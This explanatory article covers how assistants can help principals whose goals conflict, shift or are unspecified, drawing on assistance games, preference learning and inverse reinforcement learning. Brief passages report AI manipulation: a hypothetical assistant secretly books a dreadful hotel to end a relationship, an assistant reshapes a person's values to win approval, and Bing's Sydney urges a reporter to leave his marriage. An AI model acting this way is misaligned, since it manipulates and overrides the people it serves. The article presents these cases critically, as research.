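# How to Help a Person or System Whose Goals Conflict, Change or Are Unclear

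## What helping means when there is no single fixed goal

Helping someone usually means finding out what they want and then bringing it about. In the literature on artificial intelligence, the one who receives help is the principal, which may be a person, a group or some other system, and the one who gives it, human or machine, is the assistant. Most formal models of assistance assume that the principal has one fixed goal, so the assistant only has to discover what it is. Few real principals fit this assumption. People want incompatible things and change their minds, departments within a company pursue conflicting goals, and ecosystems do not state goals at all. Doctors, consultants and foresters still help such principals every day, and sometimes harm them, so "help" has some meaning even where the standard model does not apply. Work on the question comes from preference inference (working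 out what someone wants from choices, statements or other evidence), decision theory, and natural resource management, which deals with systems that cannot be asked what they want.

### The rainforest exchange

Alex Flint, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), raised a hard case in June 2020, after a workshop at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Suppose someone wants to build a machine that assists a rainforest. Its plants and animals spend a lot of energy competing with one another, so it is hard to see the forest as pursuing a unified set of goals. Yet clearing a large area of trees or releasing a synthetic pathogen would badly damage the forest, and preventing either would protect it. Flint asked whether an AI system ought to be able to watch a rainforest and work out what assisting it would mean.

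Rohin Shah, a researcher from the same centre, did not find the example compelling. To him, "help the rainforest" meant something only to the extent that he could model the forest as an agent, figure out what it was trying to do, and help it do that. The phrase could also mean doing what environmentalists want, but then it is about human desires rather than the forest.

Flint pressed Shah with other cases. He suggested that economic advice or military assistance can help a country without simply helping each of its citizens, although a country is a long way from being an agent. Helping a tree seems even easier, since one can bring it water and nutrients, clean parasites off its bark and cut away dead branches, yet it is far from obvious that a tree has goals. Shah thought that his view covered both cases. A tree takes in water and nutrients and produces fruit and seeds, which would not happen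 at random, so helping it means making it succeed more at that. He admitted to taking a shortcut with the country: money and power are useful for almost any goal it might have, so an assistant can supply them without working out which goal it is, though ideally the assistant would find out.

Shah did revise his use of the word "agent" after reading *The ground of optimization*, an essay Flint published the same month. He now claimed that helping X means something only when one views X as an optimizing system. The essay defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting points, and continues to do so after disturbances. A tree qualifies, even though no part of it is "doing" the optimizing to the rest, because when cut at the base it sprouts a new trunk and grows towards full size again. Billiard balls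 in motion do not qualify, because a nudge to one changes where they all come to rest.

The new wording widens Shah's claim, perhaps too far. A ball rolling in a valley is also an optimizing system on Flint's definition, but nobody thinks that pushing it downhill benefits it. So a tendency towards some state may be necessary for help to make sense, but it isn't enough to make reaching that state a benefit. What counts as help also depends on which system is being helped. The parasites on Flint's tree are living things with tendencies of their own. Someone tending the tree would readily remove them, but someone tending the forest, which includes both the tree and the parasites, would find it harder to decide whether to do so.

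Flint thought that interpreting a living thing as an agent and then serving its goals is one way to help it, but may not be the only one. He admitted that he did not know how to do without the agent model, but doing so seemed more plausible to him than working hard to fit everything to a model that often describes it badly. Later work has not really settled the question. *AvE* (2020), a method for training assistants to widen what a person is able to do, does not require guessing the person's goal, but still assumes that the person has one.

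The dispute may matter less than it seems in ordinary cases. Shah shared the intuition that it should not be too hard to add some value for anything roughly like an agent while avoiding massive harm, and that this becomes less clear as situations become more extreme. But another participant thought that helping a person might turn out to be hardly better defined than helping a rainforest. Whether that is right depends on how well people fit the model researchers have built of them.

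### The assistance game

That model is the assistance game, in which an assistant serves a reward function that only the principal knows. A reward function is a rule that scores each outcome by how well it serves a goal.

Its direct ancestor is the hidden-goal model in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014). At the start of an episode, a person picks one goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The person and the assistant then take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and every action the person takes, but not the goal. Since the person's actions depend on the goal, they are evidence about it. On its turn, the assistant can act or do nothing, and it tries to maximise the total reward from the person's point of view. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best course of assistance is PSPACE-complete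 even in this narrow problem, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems.

In the hidden-goal model the person is part of the environment and behaves according to a given policy. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player, who can choose actions partly for what they teach. Their game has these ingredients:

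- a set of world states $S$, with a set of actions $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the robot;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ whose numbers depend on which $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is the true one;
- a starting distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, which both players know, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

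Play begins with a random draw of $s_0$ and $\theta$ from $P_0$. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. At each step both see the state, both act, each observes what the other did, and both receive the same reward. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

In a small example of the game from the paper, a human wants office supplies and values $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples at $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$. The human moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human has $\theta = 0.49$, a very slight preference for staples, and the robot starts out treating every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes the human is acting this way would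 infer from two staples that $\theta$ is below one half, on average a quarter, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that $\theta$ is about one half and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second. The human has a reason to teach the robot because they share a reward, even though no rule of the game calls for teaching.

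The example also shows that the game leaves out goals that conflict, change or are unclear. A human with $\theta = 0.5$ has an exact rate of exchange between paperclips and staples, so is not torn between them. The game can include several goals, but only after someone has settled how much of one is worth how much of another. The human also knows this rate from the start, and it doesn't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the members of $\Theta$ "static reward parameters", and the game draws $\theta$ only once, before anyone moves.

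Researchers have since made the assistance game much larger while still assuming a fixed goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, where $\theta$ is the finished house and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. In tests with a simulated builder and unfamiliar houses, the assistant cut the builder's place-and-break actions from about 200 to 158, and it shortened real players' work too. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player knocked out one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. That inference is sound because the player wanted the same house all along. A player who had liked the high walls and then changed their mind would knock out the same block, and the assistance game cannot represent the difference.

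The standard assumption is still that the human has a single goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses one goal parameter that the human knows and the robot does not. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the assistance game as an exchange of signals, but the human's hidden type remains a single utility function with added noise.

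Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, do let the preference change from round to round. Over a long run, their learning methods achieve at least about 63 per cent ($1 - 1/e$) of the reward that the best unchanging pair of policies would have achieved. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. But the guarantee requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning how to assist has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier rounds, and so to what the assistant did in them.

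One possible repair is to write the changes into $\theta$ itself, so that the "fixed" goal becomes a long conditional, such as sweet things in one decade and healthy things in the next. Shah, who agreed in the rainforest discussion that the fixed reward function was the game's most glaring fault, doubted that an assistant could generalise from such conditionals. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection. Even an assistant that knows exactly how a person's reward function changes, and tracks it as part of the state of the world, may not know which version of the person should judge the result. Russell and Anca Dragan, who helped devise the 2016 game, co-wrote the paper.

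### A principal made of parts

A principal's goals can change over time, but they can also conflict at a single moment, which is the case Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar consider in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023). They point out that most definitions of alignment describe a relation in which system A does what system H wants. One can then ask whether H is aligned with itself, and for humans the answer is either unclear or plainly no.

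Their toy model of H has three components: a set of parts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ with different goals or motivations, a model of the world that the parts share, and an aggregation rule, $\Sigma$, that turns what the parts want into what H does, given that world model. The parts may or may not resemble little agents. In a committee, $\Sigma$ might be a majority vote; in a person, it is whatever process turns mixed feelings into action. "What H wants" could refer to the output of $\Sigma$, to what the individual parts want, or to the output of a Pareto-optimal rule, one whose result cannot be improved for one part without making it worse for another.

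In an example from Kulveit and Hadshar, someone asks an AI assistant to choose a nice destination for a holiday with their partner. Suppose one part of this person wants to keep the relationship and another wants to leave it. We can give three possible bookings made-up scores out of ten.

| Booking | Part that wants to stay | Part that wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's resort | 6 | 1 |
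| A town where old friends live | 7 | 4 |
| A dreadful hotel | 0 | 8 |

Left alone, the person would book last year's resort out of habit, without ever thinking of the town. An assistant that serves the output of $\Sigma$ books the resort. It respects how the person actually decides, but it also carries over any neglect built into that process, in this case neglect of the part that wants to leave. A further danger is that a more capable assistant may learn how $\Sigma$ works and then win approval by changing the person. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone asking for help to be more productive at work, and an assistant that responds by making them care less about friends, family, sport and art.

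An assistant that serves the parts has to weigh them by some rule of its own. In Kulveit and Hadshar's holiday story, the assistant simulates years of the person's inner dialogue, concludes that only fear of living alone keeps the couple together, and books somewhere horrible to provoke the quarrel that will end the relationship. If the simulation leads the assistant to give 70 per cent of the weight to the part that wants to leave, the horrible hotel scores 5.6, the town 4.9 and the resort 2.5. The town would have won easily with equal weights, so the result depends on a judgement about the person that the person never made.

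The Pareto-optimal reading rules out the resort, since the town is better for both parts. It does not rule out the dreadful hotel, because every alternative is worse for the leaving part. Pareto-optimality excludes any option that could be improved on for one part without making the other worse off, but choosing among the remaining options also requires a bargaining rule.

The toy model is a thought experiment with no data behind it, and the holiday goes horribly partly because the assistant acts on its conclusions in secret. A good friend with the same suspicions would more likely mention the town or ask how things were going at home. Although the example is exaggerated, it shows that one request from one person with settled feelings can support three different bookings. If the assistant's designers never chose a reading, it will end up with one of the three by accident.

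### Plural, unspecified and unstable goals

In the assistance game, the principal has a single, fixed $\theta$ and knows what it is. Each of these three assumptions can fail on its own.

Goals are plural when one principal holds several at the same time and cannot fully achieve them all. The principal then has reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Organisations are the clearest case. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his marriage. On Kulveit and Hadshar's account, whether this served Microsoft depends on which part of the company one means. One part probably craved the attention, another worried about bad press, and a third cared only about shareholder value and might have preferred the chatbot to seem too capable rather than not capable enough.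 These are guesses, though plausible ones for a large company.

A goal is unspecified when the principal has not stated it, or has not formed it for the case at hand. An ecosystem is the extreme example. The rainforest cannot state how much flooding or how many deer would be acceptable, so people who speak on its behalf have to supply a standard. Individuals are often in a milder version of the same position. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs the person is still discovering. Such a person cannot teach the robot as the paperclip maker did, because they have no finished $\theta$ to convey, and methods that treat their choices as near-optimal can fail.

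A goal is unstable when it differs from one time or setting to another, so that $\theta$ becomes $\theta_t$. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and help her order fast food. Each instruction is clear when she gives it, but the assistant has to work out whether the earlier or the later Alice has authority.

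In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly object that using any reward function to represent a person assumes that the person's preferences are static, complete, and independent of context and of other people. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or values both equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often lack complete preferences because they construct them from reasons and values as needed, and because some of their values can't be measured on a common scale.

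The three conditions can occur together. Alice may have wanted both health and fast food all along, with her illness drawing her attention to one and a long day to the other, and she may never have considered what an assistant should do if she changed her mind. It is still useful to tell the conditions apart because they call for different remedies. If she has a preference she hasn't voiced, asking will reveal it. If she is torn, her answer will be honest but incomplete, and if her wants are shifting, it will soon be out of date. Help is still possible in these conditions. Carroll and colleagues found fault with all eight formal objectives they tried for principals who change, but they remark that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a unifying theory.

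In practice, the assistant usually starts by working out whether the goals conflict, are changing or are unclear. It infers what it can about them from the evidence and asks the principal when an answer is worth the interruption. It then looks for an action that serves several goals tolerably well at once, avoids irreversible damage, and leaves the principal able to absorb shocks and choose differently later. Goals may shift while it acts, sometimes because of its actions, so it has to allow for this and check afterwards whether the principal is better off.

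## Telling conflict, vagueness, change and noise apart

Suppose an assistant has a record showing that Alice's last ten lunches were six salads and four orders of fast food. If the four were slips, such as tapping the wrong button, the assistant should average them out and order salad. If she wants both health and fast food, it should look for a compromise, perhaps a low-salt burger. If she has never settled what she wants from lunch, it should ask her. If the four most recent lunches were the fast food, she may have changed her mind, in which case the salads are out of date. The same six-to-four count fits all of these explanations, so the assistant has to find out why her choices differ before deciding how to respond.

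The tally alone can't settle this. *Time will tell* (2018), a paper on recovering preferences from noisy choices, points out that one can "learn" anything from such choices by making suitable assumptions about the noise. An assistant that assumes Alice often picks salad out of guilt could conclude from the same ten lunches that she prefers burgers. Better evidence comes from the order and circumstances of her choices, and from whether she gives the same answer to the same question twice.

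### Patterns in repeated choices

Noise is easiest to see when someone answers the same question twice within minutes. For *MARTER*, a model of how people choose between gambles, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) rely on experiments in which each person answers every question twice per session, with the repeats hidden among similar questions. They count a reversal within a session as error because they assume real preferences rarely change that fast. A change between sessions may be real.

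Comparing reversals within a session to reversals between sessions gives an estimate of how often someone slips and how often their real preference changes. Suppose every answer has the same independent chance $e$ of being a slip. Two answers from one session then disagree with probability $r = 2e(1-e)$. If the person's real preference has a chance $c$ of flipping between two sessions, answers from different sessions disagree with probability $r + c(1-2r)$. Someone who reverses 18 per cent of answers within a session therefore slips about 10 per cent of the time. If they reverse 31 per cent between sessions, their real preference flipped in about 20 per cent of cases. The method overestimates slips if a mood that passes in ten minutes changes an answer, and underestimates them if the person remembers their first answer and repeats it.

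*Noise in Cognition* distinguishes lapses, which can affect any choice, from noise in a person's estimates of the options, which makes answers vary more when the two estimates are similar. Conflict can also make answers vary, since someone torn between the sea and the mountains goes back and forth. One way to tell noise from conflict is to improve one option slightly. If the two holidays are nearly equal in value, a small discount on the seaside hotel should shift most choices towards it, but a person who is torn may keep wavering.

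If the cause is conflict, the answers should vary with circumstances. Alice might consistently order salad after seeing her doctor and a burger after a late shift. This can look like change if the circumstance lasts. After three months of late shifts, Alice would seem to have given up salad, and the assistant might not learn otherwise until her hours returned to normal and she started ordering it again.

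Someone with an unformed preference is likely to answer differently when the wording or the order of the options changes, and to become more consistent with experience. Careless answers can show much the same pattern, and so can careful ones if the person weighs many factors and the choice is close. Response times help a little, because people tend to answer faster when one option is clearly better. *Time will tell* shows that response times carry information about preferences that choices alone do not. But a slow answer could come from a near tie, a conflict or a question the person has never considered. Repeating the question could also form the preference that the assistant was trying to find.

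When goals really change, answers agree within a session, differ from those in earlier sessions and stay different. Fatigue and growing familiarity with the task can produce a similar pattern. Birnbaum and Wan cite experiments in which people reversed fewer choices between sessions that were close together in time, which fits a slow drift in preferences better than independent errors. Critics dispute part of this evidence, and report that Birnbaum's tests failed on the two-thirds of one data set that he had not analysed. Whoever is right, the order of choices still matters, because five choices of A followed by five of B give the same proportion as ten that alternate. In Birnbaum and Wan's simulations, methods that used only proportions could not identify the process that produced the data.

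### Who should get the kidney?

The largest of the studies that apply these ideas to moral choices is *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), in which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to allocate kidneys. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. An earlier paper, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), followed groups of 30 and 82 people through up to ten sessions.

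In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and, for each pair, chose who should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, life years to be gained and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the features and patients in random order to make the repeats harder to recognise. In two of these six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest two, four features favoured each patient.

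Participants departed from their own usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. They were also less consistent if they used many features or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the reversals are not just random noise. This seems premature, because noisy estimates would also cause more reversals when the options are nearly equal. The design would allow Birnbaum and Wan's comparison, but the stability measure pools repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, so the 6 to 20 per cent range mixes slips with changes of mind.

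Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in how people decided by fitting a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They checked how often models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). They split the participants into four groups at the median on both measures.

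| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

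Since the cut-offs are medians, the group sizes do not show how common each pattern is in the population.

When Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model did worse than the personal ones for every group. Noise alone could explain much of this, since no model can predict a random slip. But in three of four tests, the personal models' errors for people who were unsteady on both measures increased with the number of questions since training, which a constant rate of slips would not cause.

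Keswani and colleagues want an AI system to follow "legitimate" changes in people's preferences, such as those that come from reflection or from adopting new values, and to ignore changes caused by fatigue, wandering attention or bias. They admit that people's choices often don't show which kind of change has happened. The people who narrowed their attention to one or two features may have been tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide. But if they were working out what mattered to them, their later answers are better. The people who kept using many features may not have formed a preference yet, in which case the system should show them more cases. But if they think such a grave decision deserves a fresh look each time, the system could follow their current views and point out the inconsistencies.

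They propose collecting reasons as well as choices, which would probably help, but people's accounts of themselves are imperfect too. Participants with steady answers rated more features as important than their choices reflected, although the difference between groups barely reached statistical significance. The study also covered only days and had laypeople decide about imaginary patients. Even when a change is plainly legitimate, it remains unclear whether the assistant should serve the earlier or the later self.

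### What ordinary preference learning does with the mixture

Developers of chatbots often skip the diagnosis. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a single score to each response, and train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual Bradley–Terry–Luce model takes the probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ to be

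$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}},$$

where $u$ is the score. The model treats every contradiction as noise around one set of values.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when that is false. They call anything that affects a person's judgement but is not an input to the learned model "hidden context", such as who is answering, which goal they have in mind, what day it is, or a lapse of attention. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others. This happens because, at the best fit, each option's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, must equal its actual wins. An option with more wins in total therefore needs a higher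 score, whichever opponents it beat.

A person might rank three options A > B > C in 60 per cent of moments and B > C > A in the other 40 per cent.

| Option | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A wins both of its pairings by a majority, but B has the highest sum, so the learned ranking puts B first. The fitted scores predict that the person will choose B over A about 58 per cent of the time, but they actually choose A 60 per cent of the time. B ranks first because it always beats C. If C made up less than a fifth of the options that the others were compared with, A would rank first, even though nothing about the person had changed.

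Whether B is wrong depends on the diagnosis. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. B is a reasonable compromise for someone who is torn, because it never comes last. If the 40 per cent come from moments of exhaustion, A is right. If they are the most recent 40 per cent, B is right because the person's goals have changed.

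The comparisons also don't show how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the person in the first mood and 0, 10 and 9 in the second. B then averages 9.4 and A only 6. If the values are instead 10, 1 and 0 in the first mood and 0, 2 and 1 in the second, A still averages 6 but B falls to 1.4. The person makes the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the order of average values. They also prove that if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every option, the learned order does match the average values, under mild conditions. Ordinary preference learning therefore handles plain noise well but can go wrong when the contradictions follow a pattern.

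Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of values for each option. In one version, every option has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training picks the means and deviations that make the observed choices most likely. In the example, this model can match all three win rates almost exactly by giving A the highest mean and a very wide spread, with B and C close together and narrow. The assistant can then see that A is the contested option. Ranking by the mean puts A first, while ranking by a cautious low estimate puts B first.

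Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a set of chatbot comparisons in which people had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured $r^2$, the share of the variation in value that comes from the options themselves and not from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture, even though the model's training data did not show which goal the judges had used. They also tried prompts designed to draw harmful replies from a chatbot. An ordinary model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. Two distributional models did worse when ranking by the mean, at 31 and 32 per cent. When they ranked by the bottom one per cent of each option's range, the figures fell to 20 and 13 per cent, but accuracy on harmless requests also fell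 by about two percentage points.

The method is better at detecting a mixture than at explaining it. A second version, which spreads each option's value over a fixed list of levels, gave an $r^2$ of 0.53 on the harmlessness data alone, the same as the first version gave on the mixture. A low $r^2$ is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. A wide spread is also ambiguous, since it could come from a person whose goals conflict, one whose goals have changed, or one who answered carelessly.

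Asking people to rank three or more options, instead of choosing between two, can help distinguish conflict from noise. Someone who ranks A > B > C half the time and C > B > A the other half chooses each option in half of its pairings, just like someone who flips a coin. Full rankings would distinguish the two, because the first person never puts B first. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, similarly argue for three-way comparisons when people differ in ways the data do not record.

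### Committees and ecosystems

In a committee, the assistant can ask each member the same question more than once before it treats their disagreement as a conflict. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) found that people who label text contradicted themselves around 25 per cent of the time across four tasks, and that researchers rarely report such figures. If members contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the cause may be carelessness or a badly worded question. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing the mistakes or the instructions in such cases, but recording the disagreement when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. If each member answers consistently but they still disagree, the committee has plural goals. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to measure this by separating the disagreement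 due to the difficulty of the item, each person's lasting stance, and pairs of people who regularly agree or clash. In its case study, lasting stances and these pairings accounted for more of the disagreement than item difficulty did.

A committee can look confused even when none of its members is. If three members rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An outsider who saw only the votes might think the committee hadn't formed a view. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that picking the option with the highest Borda score represents a group poorly when no option beats all the others. When a committee seems to change its mind, its members may have been persuaded, or new members may have replaced them.

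Members also have a reason to mislead, which a single person's moods do not. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that rules like Borda can leave majorities dissatisfied, erase rare but important preferences, and reward strategic answers. Suppose six of ten members rank A > B > C and four rank B > C > A, so that B wins as before. If the six claim to prefer C to B, the sums become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A, their first choice, wins. The assistant would also record a false dispute over B and C, because all ten members actually prefer B to C. Asking again would not expose the lie if the six repeat it.

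An assistant can't question an ecosystem, so it has to repeat measurements instead. Counting the fish in a lake twice on the same day can reveal counting errors, much as asking a person the same question twice in a session reveals slips. Counts over many years can help separate a lasting decline from a cycle, though a slow cycle looks like a lasting decline while it is falling. Conflict appears when a change that benefits one species harms another, as with the tree and its parasites. The people who speak for the lake still decide how many fish there should be, and the assistant can repeat that question to them.

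## Inferring goals from inconsistent behaviour

Once an assistant has some idea why a person's choices vary, it can start to work out the goals behind them, which AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to produce behaviour, and the inverse problem tries to recover the reward function from behaviour. Because people don't always choose what they want, the assistant also needs an account of how goals lead to choices, including choices the person later regrets.

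### Candidate goals, a choice model and an update

The assistant gives each candidate reward function a starting probability. It then adopts a model of how the person chooses, which gives the probability of each action under each candidate. When the person acts, the assistant shifts probability towards the candidates under which that action was most likely.

The usual choice model is noisy rationality. It makes better actions more likely, but not certain:

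$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}(s,b)}}$$

Here $\mathrm{EU}(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably they pick the best action. At $\alpha = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\alpha$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Someone who values cake at 1 and fruit at 0 picks cake 73 per cent of the time if $\alpha$ is 1, and 95 per cent if it is 3. This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula again, with a reliability parameter added and later consequences included in the score.

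Bayes' rule supplies the update. If $\theta$ is a candidate and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the observed actions, then

$$P(\theta \mid a_1, \dots, a_T) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta).$$

Suppose an assistant is planning someone's walk home and deciding whether to take them past a bakery. It considers two hypotheses, "wants cake" and "wants to avoid cake but yields", and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. If the person passes the bakery, the probability that they eat cake is 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second. The person passes and eats cake. The probability of "wants cake" rises to $0.9/(0.9+0.8)$, or 53 per cent. It would take nineteen such walks in a row to bring it to 90 per cent, because eating cake is nearly as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

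The next evening, the person takes a detour around the bakery. Someone who wants cake would do this with probability 0.1, and someone trying to avoid cake with probability 0.6. The probability that the person wants cake therefore falls from 53 to 16 per cent. This one detour outweighs the evidence from about fifteen cakes eaten, so an assistant that only counted how often the person ate cake would miss its best evidence.

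The answer is only as good as the predictions that go into it. If cake lovers often take the long way home for exercise, so that "wants cake" predicts the detour with probability 0.5, the detour lowers the probability of "wants cake" only to 48 per cent. If "yields" had not been on the list, the assistant would have dismissed the detour as a slip.

### Building the bias into the model

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman derived such predictions from a model of how people give in to temptation. They objected to treating every departure from the best action as random noise, because someone who fails in the same way every day then appears to want the failure. For example, a model could correctly predict whenever a daily smoker who wishes to quit will smoke, but still be wrong about what the smoker values.

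The model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. If $k = 1$ and each step is a day, a person prefers \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow, which counts as \$55. But they prefer \$110 in 31 days (counted as \$3.44) to \$100 in 30 days (counted as \$3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the \$100. Exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same proportion each day, never produces such a reversal.

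People who discount hyperbolically may or may not foresee the reversal. Evans and colleagues call a planner naive if they expect their future self to keep to today's valuation, and sophisticated if they correctly predict the switch. In their main example, a walker can reach a vegetarian café by a short path past a donut store or by a longer path that avoids it. Suppose a donut is worth 8 when eaten and −6 one step later, while the café's meal is worth 2 when eaten and 4 one step later. The donut store is three steps away, and the café is four steps away by the short path and five by the long one. With $k = 1$, the discounted values are as follows.

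| Where the walker decides | Donut | Café by the short path | Café by the long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| At the donut store's door | 5.00 | 2.33 | – |

The two walkers have the same reward function but eat different lunches. The naive walker sets off for the café by the short path, reaches the donut store and goes in. The sophisticated walker knows that the short path would end in a donut, so compares 0.80 for that path with 0.90 for the long path and takes the long one.

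Evans and colleagues' program infers a walker's reward function together with their beliefs, type of planning, discount rate and noise. When a walker heads towards the café but ends up eating donuts, the program infers that the walker either chooses very noisily or is naive. If the walker is naive, they must value the café more than the donut, though not by much. A walker who takes a long detour to the café may simply have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. For a walker who chose donuts twice and the café once, the program gave a 59 per cent probability that they preferred the café, while a version without time inconsistency gave a higher probability to donuts.

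To check these inferences, Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to people. Of the 50 who saw the third case, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café, which is close to the program's figure. The margin of error was seven points, so this may not have been a majority. When people knew that the walker was familiar with the shops and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation for choosing the donut. Without that background, people rated false beliefs and plain preferences higher. Because the walkers were fictional, the experiments show that the program reasons somewhat like a human observer, but they can't show whether either is right. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement.

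The discount rate is another unknown. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which considers AI systems that have a duty to serve their principals' interests, notes that an assistant must either assume this rate or fit it to behaviour. Sometimes the behaviour reveals little about it. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) simulates a machine working with a human whose discount rate it does not know. In these simulations, a human with a low rate follows the same path as a consistent planner, though the exact rate hardly matters for that choice.

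An assistant can also learn about biases while it helps. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed one that offers suggestions during an unfamiliar task and lets the person reject them. In their model, the person first thinks of an action $a$ and then switches to the suggested action $a'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\hat{Q}(a') - \hat{Q}(a))}},$$

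where $\hat{Q}$ is the person's own estimate of how good an action is, and $\beta$ again measures reliability. The estimate may be wrong. Someone who refuses a museum on a day trip may dislike museums, or may think this one is further away than it is. The assistant keeps both possibilities open and updates them with every response. In simulations of day trips and stock management, it did better than an assistant that ignored biases, and better than methods that learned the reward function first and then took over the decisions. Those results come from simulated people, whose behaviour is easier to model than that of real ones.

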